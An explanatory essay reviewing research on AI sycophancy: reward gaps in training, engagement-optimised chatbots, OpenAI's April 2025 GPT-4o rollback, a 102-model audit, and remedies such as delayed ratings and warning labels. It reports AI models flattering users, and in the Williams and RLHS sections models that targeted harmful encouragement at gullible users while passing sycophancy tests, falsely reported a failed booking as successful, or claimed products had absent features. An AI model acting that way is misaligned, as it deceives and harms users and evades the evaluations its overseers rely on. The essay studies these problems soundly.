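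The same process reduces sycophancy if corrections score higher. When training optimizes weakly for the score, the result depends on which kind of answer scores higher on average. When it optimizes strongly, the highest-scoring answers matter most, so a few sycophantic answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average. Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that gaps in reward were common and changed the model's behavior in every setup they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising during training.

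Sycophancy can also grow without human raters, because companies increasingly use AI models to grade answers. The Meta researchers asked Claude to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model endorsed claims it should have challenged in 39.9 percent of cases when the criteria emphasized such values, and in 36.9 percent when they emphasized the opposite.

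The researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, and values they picked at random had effects in both directions. Still, the experiment shows that a company could make its model more sycophantic just by trying to make it kind, so sycophancy is harder to blame on competition.

### Training on customers' reactions

Paid raters may not share customers' tastes, so some companies also train on what customers do. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart reactions people can give to answers from Meta's chatbot. They chose hearts partly because these predicted whether new users stayed. Users whose share of heart reactions on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5 percent higher odds, and the same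 difference in thumbs-downs went with 7 percent lower odds. These figures don't show that pleasing answers made people stay, since people who already like a chatbot are likely both to give hearts and to return.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict users' heart reactions and added it to their rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent, and a larger weight raised it by 28 percent. Users give hearts to about one answer in a thousand, so the larger effect was roughly 0.3 extra hearts per thousand answers. The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. The larger weight also reduced the model's helpfulness score more than the small one did, and training too hard for hearts taught models to end conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

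Meta has also selected models directly for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which people use for entertainment and company. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight models released to the public increased engagement over the baseline, by up to 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. The main reward came from trained annotators who ranked answers by how engaging they were. Meta used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help select training examples.

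These are real usage and retention data, but they measure hearts and engagement rather than agreement. Neither paper reports whether people stayed with an assistant, or left it for a rival, because of how much it agreed with them. Some disagreement might even increase engagement, since people in several experiments wrote more when challenged.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what could happen if a company trained on users' ratings without enough safeguards. They trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In political conversations, the model learned to agree with even the most extreme views. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When helping with travel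 bookings, it learned to say that a failed booking had succeeded.

In the most troubling result, only 2 percent of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model learned to recognize those users and give it to them while behaving properly with everyone else. The researchers made this fairly easy by writing hints of gullibility or dependence into those users' backgrounds, and real ratings are much noisier. But the minority of customers who prefer one-sided answers might likewise change how a model treats them without changing how it treats most people. Standard sycophancy tests could easily miss this, and Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse on such tests than before training.

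### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented case of user approval helping to produce a sycophantic model. The update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

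The new model did well on most tests before release, and the users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to launch.

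The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI found that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, after two days of watching user feedback and other signals, the company had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

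In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities. In the later review, OpenAI added a sycophancy test to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behavior even when A/B tests looked good.

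The case supports part of the market argument. The company used approval from users to train the model and then gave that approval more weight than its testers' doubts, without any executive having to decide that flattery would be profitable. A company that relied only on thumbs-up ratings and A/B tests would probably have kept the update.

But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, once it recognized the problem and before it could have learned much about cancellations or long-term use. Its accounts of the episode show that complaints and reputation mattered, but they give no figures for cancellations or long-term use, so they don't show whether the update would have gained or lost customers over a year.

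The favorable A/B tests also seem to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which extra sycophancy made a chatbot slightly less popular. However, OpenAI changed several things at once, and users may have liked the changes unrelated to sycophancy. OpenAI published no numbers from the tests, so nobody outside the company can tell how much users preferred the update.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

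OpenAI met the opposite reaction in August 2025. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after users protested, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). The protesters, many of whom used the hashtag #keep4o, described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that they called its successors "cold," "robotic" and "soulless." OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

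A small share of ChatGPT use seems to have produced a large share of the complaints about GPT-5. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) examined posts on the Reddit forum for ChatGPT users in the week after the model's release. At least 406 of the 1,332 complaints, or 30.5 percent, involved emotional engagement such as therapy or companionship. An earlier study cited in the paper put such engagement at 1.8 percent of ChatGPT use. People who post on Reddit aren't typical users, so the comparison is rough, but a company that listened mainly to complaints would hear far more from emotionally attached users than their numbers justify.

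These users got GPT-4o back for about six months, which is the clearest sign in the episode that attachment to a model can change a company's decisions, though it only delayed the model's retirement. It is weaker evidence that users demanded sycophancy. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update long before, so they were not defending that version. They may have missed GPT-4o's warmth, its familiar style or their old conversations more than its tendency to agree with them.

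### An audit of 102 models

One company's experience cannot show where the whole market is heading, so Conlon and Schwardmann looked for a trend in 102 models beyond those in their experiment. The models came from 17 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Each model received the same 60 opening messages, two for each of the study's 30 decisions, in which a user leaned one way or the other. Another language model then counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each first reply.

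All 102 models gave more supporting than opposing arguments, and each model, on average, agreed with users and flattered them. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. But among models released since 2024, the share of supporting arguments fell by a statistically insignificant 0.24 percentage points a year (p = 0.766). The trends in agreement and flattery were not significant either.

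The p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1.8 to +1.4 points a year. Even at the top of that range, the share would have risen by less than 4 points between the start of 2024 and September 2026. The one-sentence instruction in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment raised the share by 15 points, so companies could easily have made their models much more agreeable on these decisions but did not.

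This is good evidence against the claim that competition has been steadily making default assistants more sycophantic, at least for practical decisions. It is much weaker evidence about why all the models lean toward the user. Before 2024, competition may have brought companies to the level of sycophancy users like, and it may have kept them there since. That would fit the experiments in which approval leveled off near the default. The lean could also come from similar training methods, or from a shared idea of what a polite answer sounds like. Every company in the audit had competitors, so there is no comparison group without competition.

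A flat trend could also result from two strong pressures that cancel out, perhaps customers' ratings encouraging agreement and new sycophancy tests discouraging it after April 2025. And in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of like-minded readers, more competition lowers the price without changing the slant, so we would expect a flat trend even if customers paid for agreement.

The audit also left out quarrels and loneliness, where agreement seems to attract people most. Its messages concerned savings, taxes and games with money. Conlon and Schwardmann tested the models through developer interfaces, with no memory of the user, and scored only first replies. They gave an obscure model the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of users. They scored replies with no arguments for either side, about 27 percent of the total, as balanced. They also had to switch to a newer grading model for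 systems released after April 2026, which could slightly distort the end of the trend.

Models differ more when a test focuses on cases where agreement is clearly wrong. In the Meta researchers' tests of 14 models, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 percent to 47.88 percent, with some Claude models near the low end. Competition has evidently not pushed every company to the same level of sycophancy, and a company can sell a model that rarely endorses a false claim.

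### Commercial pressure toward agreement

The most obvious reason for companies to make assistants agreeable is to keep customers, and it should matter most for products that people use for companionship. Nie and colleagues note that companion services such as Character.ai and Replika have attracted millions of users. People who want someone to talk to may not notice any harm from flattery, whereas a person who wants a tax figure loses money if the assistant flatters him. General assistants now serve both kinds of user. OpenAI wrote in its review that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

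Personalization may increase agreement even if the underlying model stays the same. The Meta researchers gave each of the 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question that invited the model to agree with something it should have challenged. This raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone other than the user had little effect. The users were fictional and the questions were designed to invite agreement, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in practice. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

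Memory is also commercially attractive because customers who switch have to start again with an assistant that has no information about them. A company could therefore add memory to make its product more useful and harder to leave, and make it more sycophantic as a side effect. An audit that tested models without memory would not detect the added sycophancy.

### What pushes companies the other way

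Business customers probably give companies a reason to limit sycophancy, although this argument is based on incentives rather than sales data. An employer that pays for an assistant to review contracts or write code loses money when the assistant approves bad work, and the manager who chooses the assistant is often not the person it flatters. Businesses can also test several assistants on tasks with known answers before they buy. But managers can be swayed by agreeable advice too. LaMontagne cites a study by the software company SAP in which 74 percent of senior executives said they trusted AI for advice more than their family and friends.

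According to LaMontagne, stories of psychosis and self-harm linked to AI have led to lawsuits against AI companies. These lawsuits give companies a strong reason to stop an assistant from agreeing with someone in crisis, but much less reason to stop it from praising a mediocre essay or taking a user's side against his brother, because the harm in those cases is small and hard to prove.

New laws could reach further, but companies don't yet know which rules will apply. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sycophantic AI tells users they're right 49% more than humans do* that Tennessee, Oregon and other states had passed their own AI laws, while the White House had proposed a national policy that would override state rules if Congress adopted it.

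Companies also publish rules for their models' behavior, and outsiders can hold the companies to them. OpenAI's are called the Model Spec, and the version in force in April 2025 explicitly discouraged sycophancy. That did not prevent the update, because the release process included no test of whether the model followed the rule.

The principles in OpenAI's Model Spec include honesty and transparency, so critics of a flattering model can cite them. But OpenAI also wants ChatGPT to be supportive, and acknowledges that trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects. The company still has to decide how much an honest assistant should encourage a user who asks for encouragement about a bad business plan.

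Public tests such as ELEPHANT and SycEval make it easier to embarrass a company whose model flatters people. They work best for failures that researchers have thought to measure. LaMontagne reports that Raphaël Raux, one of the MIT researchers, sees little transparency about how developers adjust sycophancy in leading models. Outsiders can measure how sycophantic a model is, but usually can't tell whether a change came from customer ratings, a new rule or an accident.

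Personality settings could weaken all of these checks. Some companies now offer several, so people who dislike flattery can turn it down. But a company can also keep a fairly honest default, do well on public tests, and still supply agreement to customers who choose it. Choosing an agreeable personality would be more like following a partisan page on Facebook than like accepting whatever ChatGPT says, and people's news reading was most one-sided when they chose the pages themselves. Companies could provide the evidence on real demand that is missing from the GPT-4o case by publishing how many people pick each personality and how long they stay.

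## Making accuracy matter to users

If companies make AI assistants agreeable because users reward agreement, one remedy is to change what users reward. In the older experiments, people stopped favoring information they agreed with when opposing information was more useful. AI users might likewise care less about agreement if they had more reason to be right.

### Paying for correct answers

Paying people for correct answers makes them somewhat less partisan in what they say they believe. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) asked 462 Americans whether each of 16 political headlines, half of them false, was accurate. Half the participants could earn up to a dollar for correct answers. The study measured partisan bias as the number of headlines favoring their own side that people accepted, minus the number favoring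 the other side. Payment raised the average score only from 10.4 to 11.0, but it reduced partisan bias by 31 percent. Most of the change came from true headlines that favored the other party, which unpaid participants accepted 38 percent of the time and paid participants 52 percent.

The researchers found similar effects in three more experiments, though they mention a study by others in which payment increased belief in false news. In the first experiment, payment also made people slightly more careful about which headlines they would share, but it did not in the next two.

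People may have called some of these headlines false because they embarrassed their own party, while suspecting they were true, and stopped pretending when it cost them money. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) therefore used claims that participants had probably never seen in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*. They summarized 20 findings from academic journals, reversed half of them, and asked liberals and conservatives which were true. Paying participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducting 10 cents for each mistake reduced partisan bias by 33.5 percent. In a sample from a different recruitment site, with $1.50 at stake each way, the reduction was only 21.6 percent. The remaining bias cost those participants an average of $7.20 each.

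In another experiment by Stein and colleagues, some participants gained 50 cents for accepting a true claim, lost $1.50 for accepting a false one, and neither gained nor lost by rejecting a claim. Accepting a claim therefore made sense only if they thought it at least 75 percent likely to be true (0.75 × $0.50 = 0.25 × $1.50). More than half of the bias remained, which suggests that many participants were confident in their mistakes.

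People usually ask an assistant about things they don't already know, so the results for unfamiliar claims are a better guide to AI use than the results for headlines. They suggest that many users who sincerely want the truth would still find an answer more believable if it agreed with them.

### What people read when accuracy pays

*Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* tested whether paying people for correct answers changes what they choose to read. In a July 2020 survey, 1,447 Democrats and Republicans answered questions about COVID-19. Before each question, they picked one of five reports to read: one from a left-leaning outlet, one from a right-leaning outlet, two from mainstream outlets and one from a public health expert. Republicans were 34 percentage points more likely than Democrats to pick the right-leaning outlet. Offering 25 cents or a dollar per correct answer had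 no detectable effect on these choices, even though the partisan outlets' articles sometimes omitted the fact needed to answer the question.

The risk to people's own health didn't make the two parties agree much more, either. The average gap in how often they answered correctly was 29 percentage points on the COVID-19 questions, compared with 32 points on subjects such as immigrant crime and climate change. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, also found that payment did not affect the partisan divide in what people chose to read. That divide was about the same as the one in the participants' own web browsing.

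A dollar may have been too little. People may also have thought they were already choosing the most accurate source. If a Republican believes that Fox News is more reliable than CNN, a reward for accuracy gives him another reason to read Fox News.

Choosing more carefully can even strengthen people's preference for information they agree with. In the older experiments, people strongly favored articles they agreed with when they had to pick a fixed number. A limit presumably makes people look for the best articles, and those they agree with seem better argued. Being responsible for someone else's decision did not reliably reduce this preference, either.

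Having to answer to other people probably helps only if those people want the truth. In Rathje and colleagues' second experiment, participants paid to identify headlines their own party would like were no better than unpaid participants at telling true headlines from false ones. Those paid for both this and accuracy did worse than those paid only for accuracy. Someone who asks an assistant for help with a post to impress his political allies has a similar conflict of motives.

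### Reminders to be accurate

Companies are unlikely to pay users for correct beliefs, but they could remind them that accuracy matters. In their fourth experiment, with 983 people, Rathje and colleagues had some participants read a short text about how most people value accuracy and how sharing false content can hurt a person's reputation. In the text, the researchers also asked participants to be as accurate as possible and promised them feedback. These participants accepted 44 percent of the true headlines that favored the other party, compared with 35 percent in the control group (d = 0.29) and 49 percent among people who were paid.

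The message therefore had nearly two thirds of the effect of payment. But it combined several elements, and the promise of feedback may have mattered most. An AI company could easily show the rest of the message, but it usually can't tell users later whether they were right. People might also stop noticing a reminder they saw every day.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that just drawing attention to accuracy can reduce the sharing of misinformation, but they argue that such measures have limited effects on people who sincerely believe a false claim. A reminder might prompt users to check an answer they already doubt, but it would do less when the answer seems obviously right because it matches their own view.

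### Rating answers before and after the truth

A user who gives an agreeing answer five stars may enjoy agreement, or may think the answer is right because it matches her own. The registered experiment by Caprini and colleagues is designed to distinguish these two explanations. Half of the 800 participants rate each AI answer before learning the correct one, as the people who produce preference data usually do. The other half rate it afterward. All participants first report whether they believe the AI is correct, with an incentive to answer honestly.

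Suppose a participant answers a question incorrectly, and the AI gives either the same wrong answer or a different wrong one. Suppose also that she would give two extra stars to an answer she was sure was correct, and half a star for agreement in itself. Before learning the truth, she thinks the agreeing answer is 70 percent likely to be right and the other one 30 percent likely. The agreeing answer's advantage is then

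before the truth: 0.5 + 2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 1.3 stars

after the truth: 0.5 + 2 × (0 − 0) = 0.5 stars

Learning the truth removes the 0.8 stars that came from her mistake about accuracy but leaves the 0.5 stars that came from enjoying agreement. If she cared only about accuracy, the advantage would fall to zero.

The experiment also varies how agreeable the AI is while keeping its accuracy nearly constant. When participants are wrong, the AI repeats their answer 45 percent of the time in one group and 25 percent in another, but gives the correct answer about equally often (44 and 47 percent). Half the participants answer English and math questions like those on the SAT, a college entrance exam, and the other half answer questions about social groups where false beliefs are common. At the end, the researchers measure how much participants would pay for an AI that fits their ratings.

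If people stop preferring agreeable answers once they know the truth, companies could reduce sycophancy by collecting ratings after users have learned whether the answers were right. Users who learned about their assistant's errors would also favor a more accurate rival. If people still prefer agreement, better information would not be enough, and a company would have to please them some other way, such as by disagreeing warmly, or accept losing some business by being honest.

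The registration, from May 2026, lists the study as in development, and Caprini and colleagues do not appear to have published results yet. They mention a pilot in which the smallest effect was 0.62 standard deviations. This was apparently the difference in how people who knew the truth rated agreeing and disagreeing wrong answers. They do not say which kind people preferred.

Learning the truth may change how people feel about agreement. A participant who has just discovered her mistake may resent an AI that repeated it, even if she would otherwise have enjoyed the agreement. Ratings given after the truth is revealed could therefore understate how much sycophancy appeals to ordinary users, who often never learn that they were wrong.

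### Training on what happened afterward

Companies could also train their models on later ratings. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot that knew facts about the products that its customers did not. For example, a customer who needed a television with 8K resolution might have to ask the chatbot which ones had it. The researchers trained one version on ratings given at the end of the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as the customer learning whether the television she had bought was really 8K. Language models played the customers and raters.

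The version trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that products had features they lacked. As training continued, customers gave it higher ratings but made worse purchases. The researchers then tested both versions with 100 people each. In the table, the value of a purchase is −1 if the product lacked what the customer needed, 0 if she bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

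| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that asked for ratings only at the end of the conversation would have thought the two versions were equally good. OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update in April 2025 may have had the same weakness, since they relied partly on users' immediate reactions.

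The simulated outcomes do not have to be perfectly accurate. A customer who rates the chatbot immediately has to guess how her purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can make her guess more optimistic by exaggerating. Exaggeration can't change a simulated outcome, because the simulation does not depend on the chatbot's claims about the product.

This chatbot misled people about products rather than agreeing with their opinions, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about sycophancy. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, training on later ratings improved the original model's score only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667, while training on immediate ratings worsened it to 0.700.

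*The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants sent political messages to others and could win $100 if the recipient thought the message was true. This reward made their messages less truthful. Senders could also give up five cents to be certain of learning the recipient's party, and then choose a message to suit it. An AI company that rewards its model for seeming accurate may likewise get a model that tells users what they already find plausible.

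Outside the laboratory, a company could ask users a week later whether the code ran or the tax office accepted the return. Few would reply, and users with complaints might be the most likely to. Outcomes also depend on luck, so sound investment advice will sometimes get a bad rating, though this matters less when a company averages over many users. The company would find it much harder to know what to ask after advice about a family quarrel, because a brother may stay angry even if the user did nothing wrong.

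### Warning labels

Warning people about sycophancy can make an assistant less attractive without clearly reducing its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to an assistant about a real quarrel, and instructed the assistant to take their side. One group saw no label. Another saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI, which made no detectable difference. A third saw a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong," and a fourth saw the same warning with a statement that this can harm relationships and well-being.

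The table shows the effects of the two stronger labels, in standard deviations, compared with no label.

| | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to return | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

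In Cheng's earlier live chats, people were about 0.31 standard deviations more willing to return to an agreeing assistant than to a disapproving one. A label that reduces this willingness by 0.11 to 0.15 removes a third to a half of the agreeing assistant's advantage. That would matter to a company, although participants only stated an intention and did not choose between products.

The evidence that labels do not reduce influence is less conclusive than the title suggests. The researchers decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. But the confidence intervals for people's belief that they were in the right extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, so the labels may have had a small but useful effect. The researchers do cite a separate study in which warnings did not prevent sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident about politics.

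Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a label changes what people think about the assistant, while sycophancy may work by making them feel understood. Neither of the stronger labels reduced that feeling. People may also accept that flattery misleads others but doubt that it misleads them. The MIT experiment that LaMontagne describes will measure how far participants recognize an assistant's sycophancy, which may show whether noticing it leads to better decisions.

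Warnings have worked better against AI that tries to change people's minds. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people in which a general warning reduced the AI's effect on attitudes and beliefs by 46 percent. The two kinds of warning may have had different results because people have more reason to resist a chatbot they know is trying to persuade them than one that supports what they already think.

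Research on misinformation found the same gap between choice and influence. *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources* (Chun, Durbin and colleagues, 2024) tested messages that warned people about false information and refuted it in advance. The messages made people less likely to choose unreliable sources but did not neutralize the misinformation.

If labels make people less willing to return to sycophantic assistants, competition could favor honest ones, even if the labels don't protect people during a conversation. Lawmakers in California and New York have considered bills on labels for companion chatbots. A rule that only requires a chatbot to identify itself as AI would probably not help, since a banner that did this had no detectable effect on trust or willingness to return.

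### Public sycophancy scores

Users could learn something from a public score that they are unlikely to notice on their own, since people in the study by Naveed and Fain were about as satisfied with the most sycophantic persona as with the default. No experiment described here tests whether people would switch assistants after seeing such a score, so the best available evidence comes from research on news.

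Research on demand for accurate news is discouraging. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2019) found that people who learned that a news outlet was more likely to make false claims did not reduce their demand for it. In a later experiment, *Do people demand fact-checked news?* (2022), the same economists offered Democrats a newsletter about an economic relief plan. When its stories came from a source on their own side, adding fact-checking made the newsletter seem more accurate but hardly increased demand.

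*The Demand for News* (2024) reports an experiment in which American voters were told that an outlet was biased to the left, biased to the right or unbiased. When told of the bias, right-wing voters wanted left-biased news much less but did not turn away from right-biased news, and left-wing voters did the reverse. A sycophantic assistant is biased toward whoever is using it, which is the kind of bias that people in the experiment were willing to accept. Some users might even choose an assistant because it has a high sycophancy score.

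Sycophancy scores seem more useful to buyers such as hospitals and schools than to individual users, because these institutions have less reason to value flattery. A hospital or school would still need a score that measures the form of sycophancy relevant to its use.

### When users want comfort

The main objection to all these measures is that many people who want agreement are not trying to be accurate. In the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the agreeing assistant seemed to appeal to people because it made them feel understood, not because of its advice. A man who wants to feel better after a row with his brother may already know that the assistant is on his side, so reminding him about accuracy probably won't give him what he wants.

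The objection is strongest when nothing depends on the answer. Someone grieving over a decision she can't reverse may need kindness more than a verdict on whether she decided well. But people often act on comforting answers. In the experiments on quarrels, users of an agreeing assistant were less willing to apologize, and the brother who didn't get an apology had no say in what the assistant told the user. Users can also welcome comforting advice today and regret it next month. Detecting that regret would require asking them to rate the advice later, rather than at the end of the conversation.

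Ratings collected later are most promising for code, taxes and purchases, where users want to be right and eventually find out whether they were. Conlon and Schwardmann found that even a somewhat sycophantic chatbot improved accuracy on problems with a correct answer, so companies would be building on something their models already do fairly well. Encouraging users to check answers is riskier, because in Cheng and Reshidi's model, companies have more reason to flatter users if those users mainly check the answers that surprise them.

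On political questions, a reminder might help people accept an unwelcome fact they already half believe, but it is unlikely to get them to read different sources, since even payment did not. For quarrels and other personal problems, a clear label may make a sycophantic assistant less popular, but it can't be relied on to stop people from believing what the assistant tells them. To prevent that, the company would have to change the model's answers.

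## Widening what users ask and see

News readers can expose themselves selectively by choosing a source. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) suggests that people who rely on one assistant can do the same through how they phrase their prompts, perhaps without noticing. Someone who asks why coffee is healthy will mostly read about its benefits, while someone who asks the same assistant why it is harmful will mostly read about its risks. A company could correct for this by having its assistant answer a broader question than the user asked, which might work even for users who don't particularly want to be challenged.

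### How beliefs get into a question

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people. In the first, 768 people rated their beliefs on six subjects, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and wrote a search term for each. Most terms were neutral. The share that leaned one way ranged from 9 percent for crime rates to 34 percent for the economic effects of coronavirus. The direction of the terms correlated only weakly with people's existing beliefs (0.13 to 0.24).

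The correlation was 0.34 when 713 people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 percent of them said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, and excluding them hardly changed the result. Defense motivation therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the slant, and people may just start from what they already have in mind.

Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad." Afterward, the gap between the two groups' beliefs ranged from 0.29 standard deviations on crime rates to 1.39 on nuclear energy. When people searched for different caffeine phrases but were secretly shown the same results, their beliefs did not differ, so the search results had changed people's minds, not the phrase itself. In another experiment, 346 students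 in the Netherlands searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then picked an energy drink to take home. Of those who had searched for benefits, 52 percent took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36 percent of those who had searched for risks.

ChatGPT's answers had similar effects. Among 774 people who read its reply to one of these slanted phrases, beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation depending on the phrase. The replies acknowledged the other side, usually at the end. Urminsky said in Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026) that a short caveat is not enough, because people respond to how much evidence they see on each side.

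Most people's questions are less slanted than the ones in these experiments. In a more realistic experiment, 751 people rated their beliefs about caffeine and then searched Google, half with their own term and half with "caffeine health benefits and risks." For each point by which people's beliefs differed before the search, they differed afterward by an average of 0.64 points in the first group and 0.55 in the second. The broad search weakened the link between initial and final beliefs, but most of it remained. Among people who chose their own terms, the direction of those terms accounted for only about 7 percent of the link (0.045 of the 0.64). People mostly kept their beliefs for other reasons, some perhaps good, since a page of search results is not much evidence.

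### Broader questions or broader answers

Leung and Urminsky asked some of 130 people to do a second search on caffeine, but their final beliefs were no further from their initial ones than those of people who searched once. A prompt to consider how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs worked better. When people considered this before an assigned search on the benefits or risks of caffeine, the gap between the benefits and risks groups was 0.87 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.67 among people who considered it only afterward. Leung and Urminsky call the prompt insufficient because a gap remained, but it removed almost half of the gap and would cost an AI company very little. It is unclear whether people would still think about such a prompt after seeing it many times.

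The researchers also tried changing the answers instead of the questions. In one experiment, 793 people asked a chatbot their own question about how age affects mental abilities. One version gave the most relevant answer, and the other covered several perspectives. Both were limited to about 250 words. People who got the broad answer ended up 0.58 points more positive about mental abilities in old age, and the two groups rated their answers as equally useful and relevant. With that many participants, the experiment would probably have detected a drop in ratings of a fifth of a standard deviation. Three experiments with a modified search engine also found no loss of usefulness or relevance.

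This is good news for a company worried about losing users, but the evidence has limits. Each participant saw only one version, and nobody chose which to use again. Participants had little reason to defend a view about caffeine or aging, and Urminsky told Chicago Booth Review that people's goals would be quite different on hot-button political issues. The experiments also measured whether participants changed their beliefs, not whether those beliefs became more accurate.

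A company could also rewrite a user's query before looking for an answer. Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons," and Urminsky says the effect of slanted wording disappeared on subjects where Bing made this kind of change. But Bing did so inconsistently, and slanted queries about caffeine still changed people's beliefs.

### Political questions to a chatbot

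People may phrase questions differently when a system answers in sentences. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 Americans research health care, sanctuary cities or student debt and then write a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a GPT-4 chatbot that drew on the same balanced collection of documents. On average, the share of a participant's queries that favored their own view exceeded the share that favored the other side by 1.5 percentage points with the search engine and by 15 to 16 points with the chatbot, whether or not it cited sources.

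People made three or four queries each, so a surplus of 15 points is only about half a query per person. The search engine's users were also selective, but later, when they chose which articles to open. They opened an average of 4.48 that agreed with them and 3.28 that did not. The chatbot may therefore have shifted some of the selection from clicking to asking, rather than creating it. The two groups' essays were equally one-sided.

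In a second experiment, Sharma, Liao and Xiao gave other participants a chatbot that either favored or opposed their view. The table shows, in percentage points, how much agreeing material exceeded opposing material.

| Chatbot | Queries | Sentences in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 42.9 | 51.7 |
| Neutral | 15.6 | 34.8 |
| Challenging | 12.3 | 15.6 |

The agreeing chatbot nearly tripled the slant in people's queries, yet they did not reliably rate it as more biased than the neutral one. Sycophancy can build on itself this way, because an agreeable answer leads to a more one-sided next question. The challenging chatbot barely changed what people asked. It seemed to make their essays more balanced, although the difference from the neutral group was borderline (p = 0.05). A chatbot's answers can apparently affect what people write even if they keep asking the same kinds of questions.

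Newer research has found less slant in people's prompts. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* describes three studies of political conversations with ChatGPT. The first, with samples of 508 and 533 people, found limited evidence that participants' prompts sought agreement and none that they avoided disagreement. In the second, 970 people reacted to answers that supported their views, contradicted them or gave both sides. They found the contradicting answers least credible, and those answers made them more likely to seek agreement next. In the third, 495 people chose from previews of arguments and picked more that agreed with them. Selective exposure was therefore clearer when people had an answer to react to or previews to choose from.

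Some users also try to avoid being flattered. Bruns (2026), in *Patterns in the Use of ChatGPT for Information Validation*, summarizes a conference paper by Evelyn Jonas in which about 50 Germans who were skeptical of nuclear power watched a video in favor of it and then looked into the subject with ChatGPT. About half of their first prompts were neutral, and only a small share asked for arguments on one side, because participants expected ChatGPT to agree with them and wanted to prevent that. They were less careful with the answers, since half asked for sources but barely skimmed them, and few checked the answers elsewhere. Participants knew researchers were watching, so they may have been more careful than usual.

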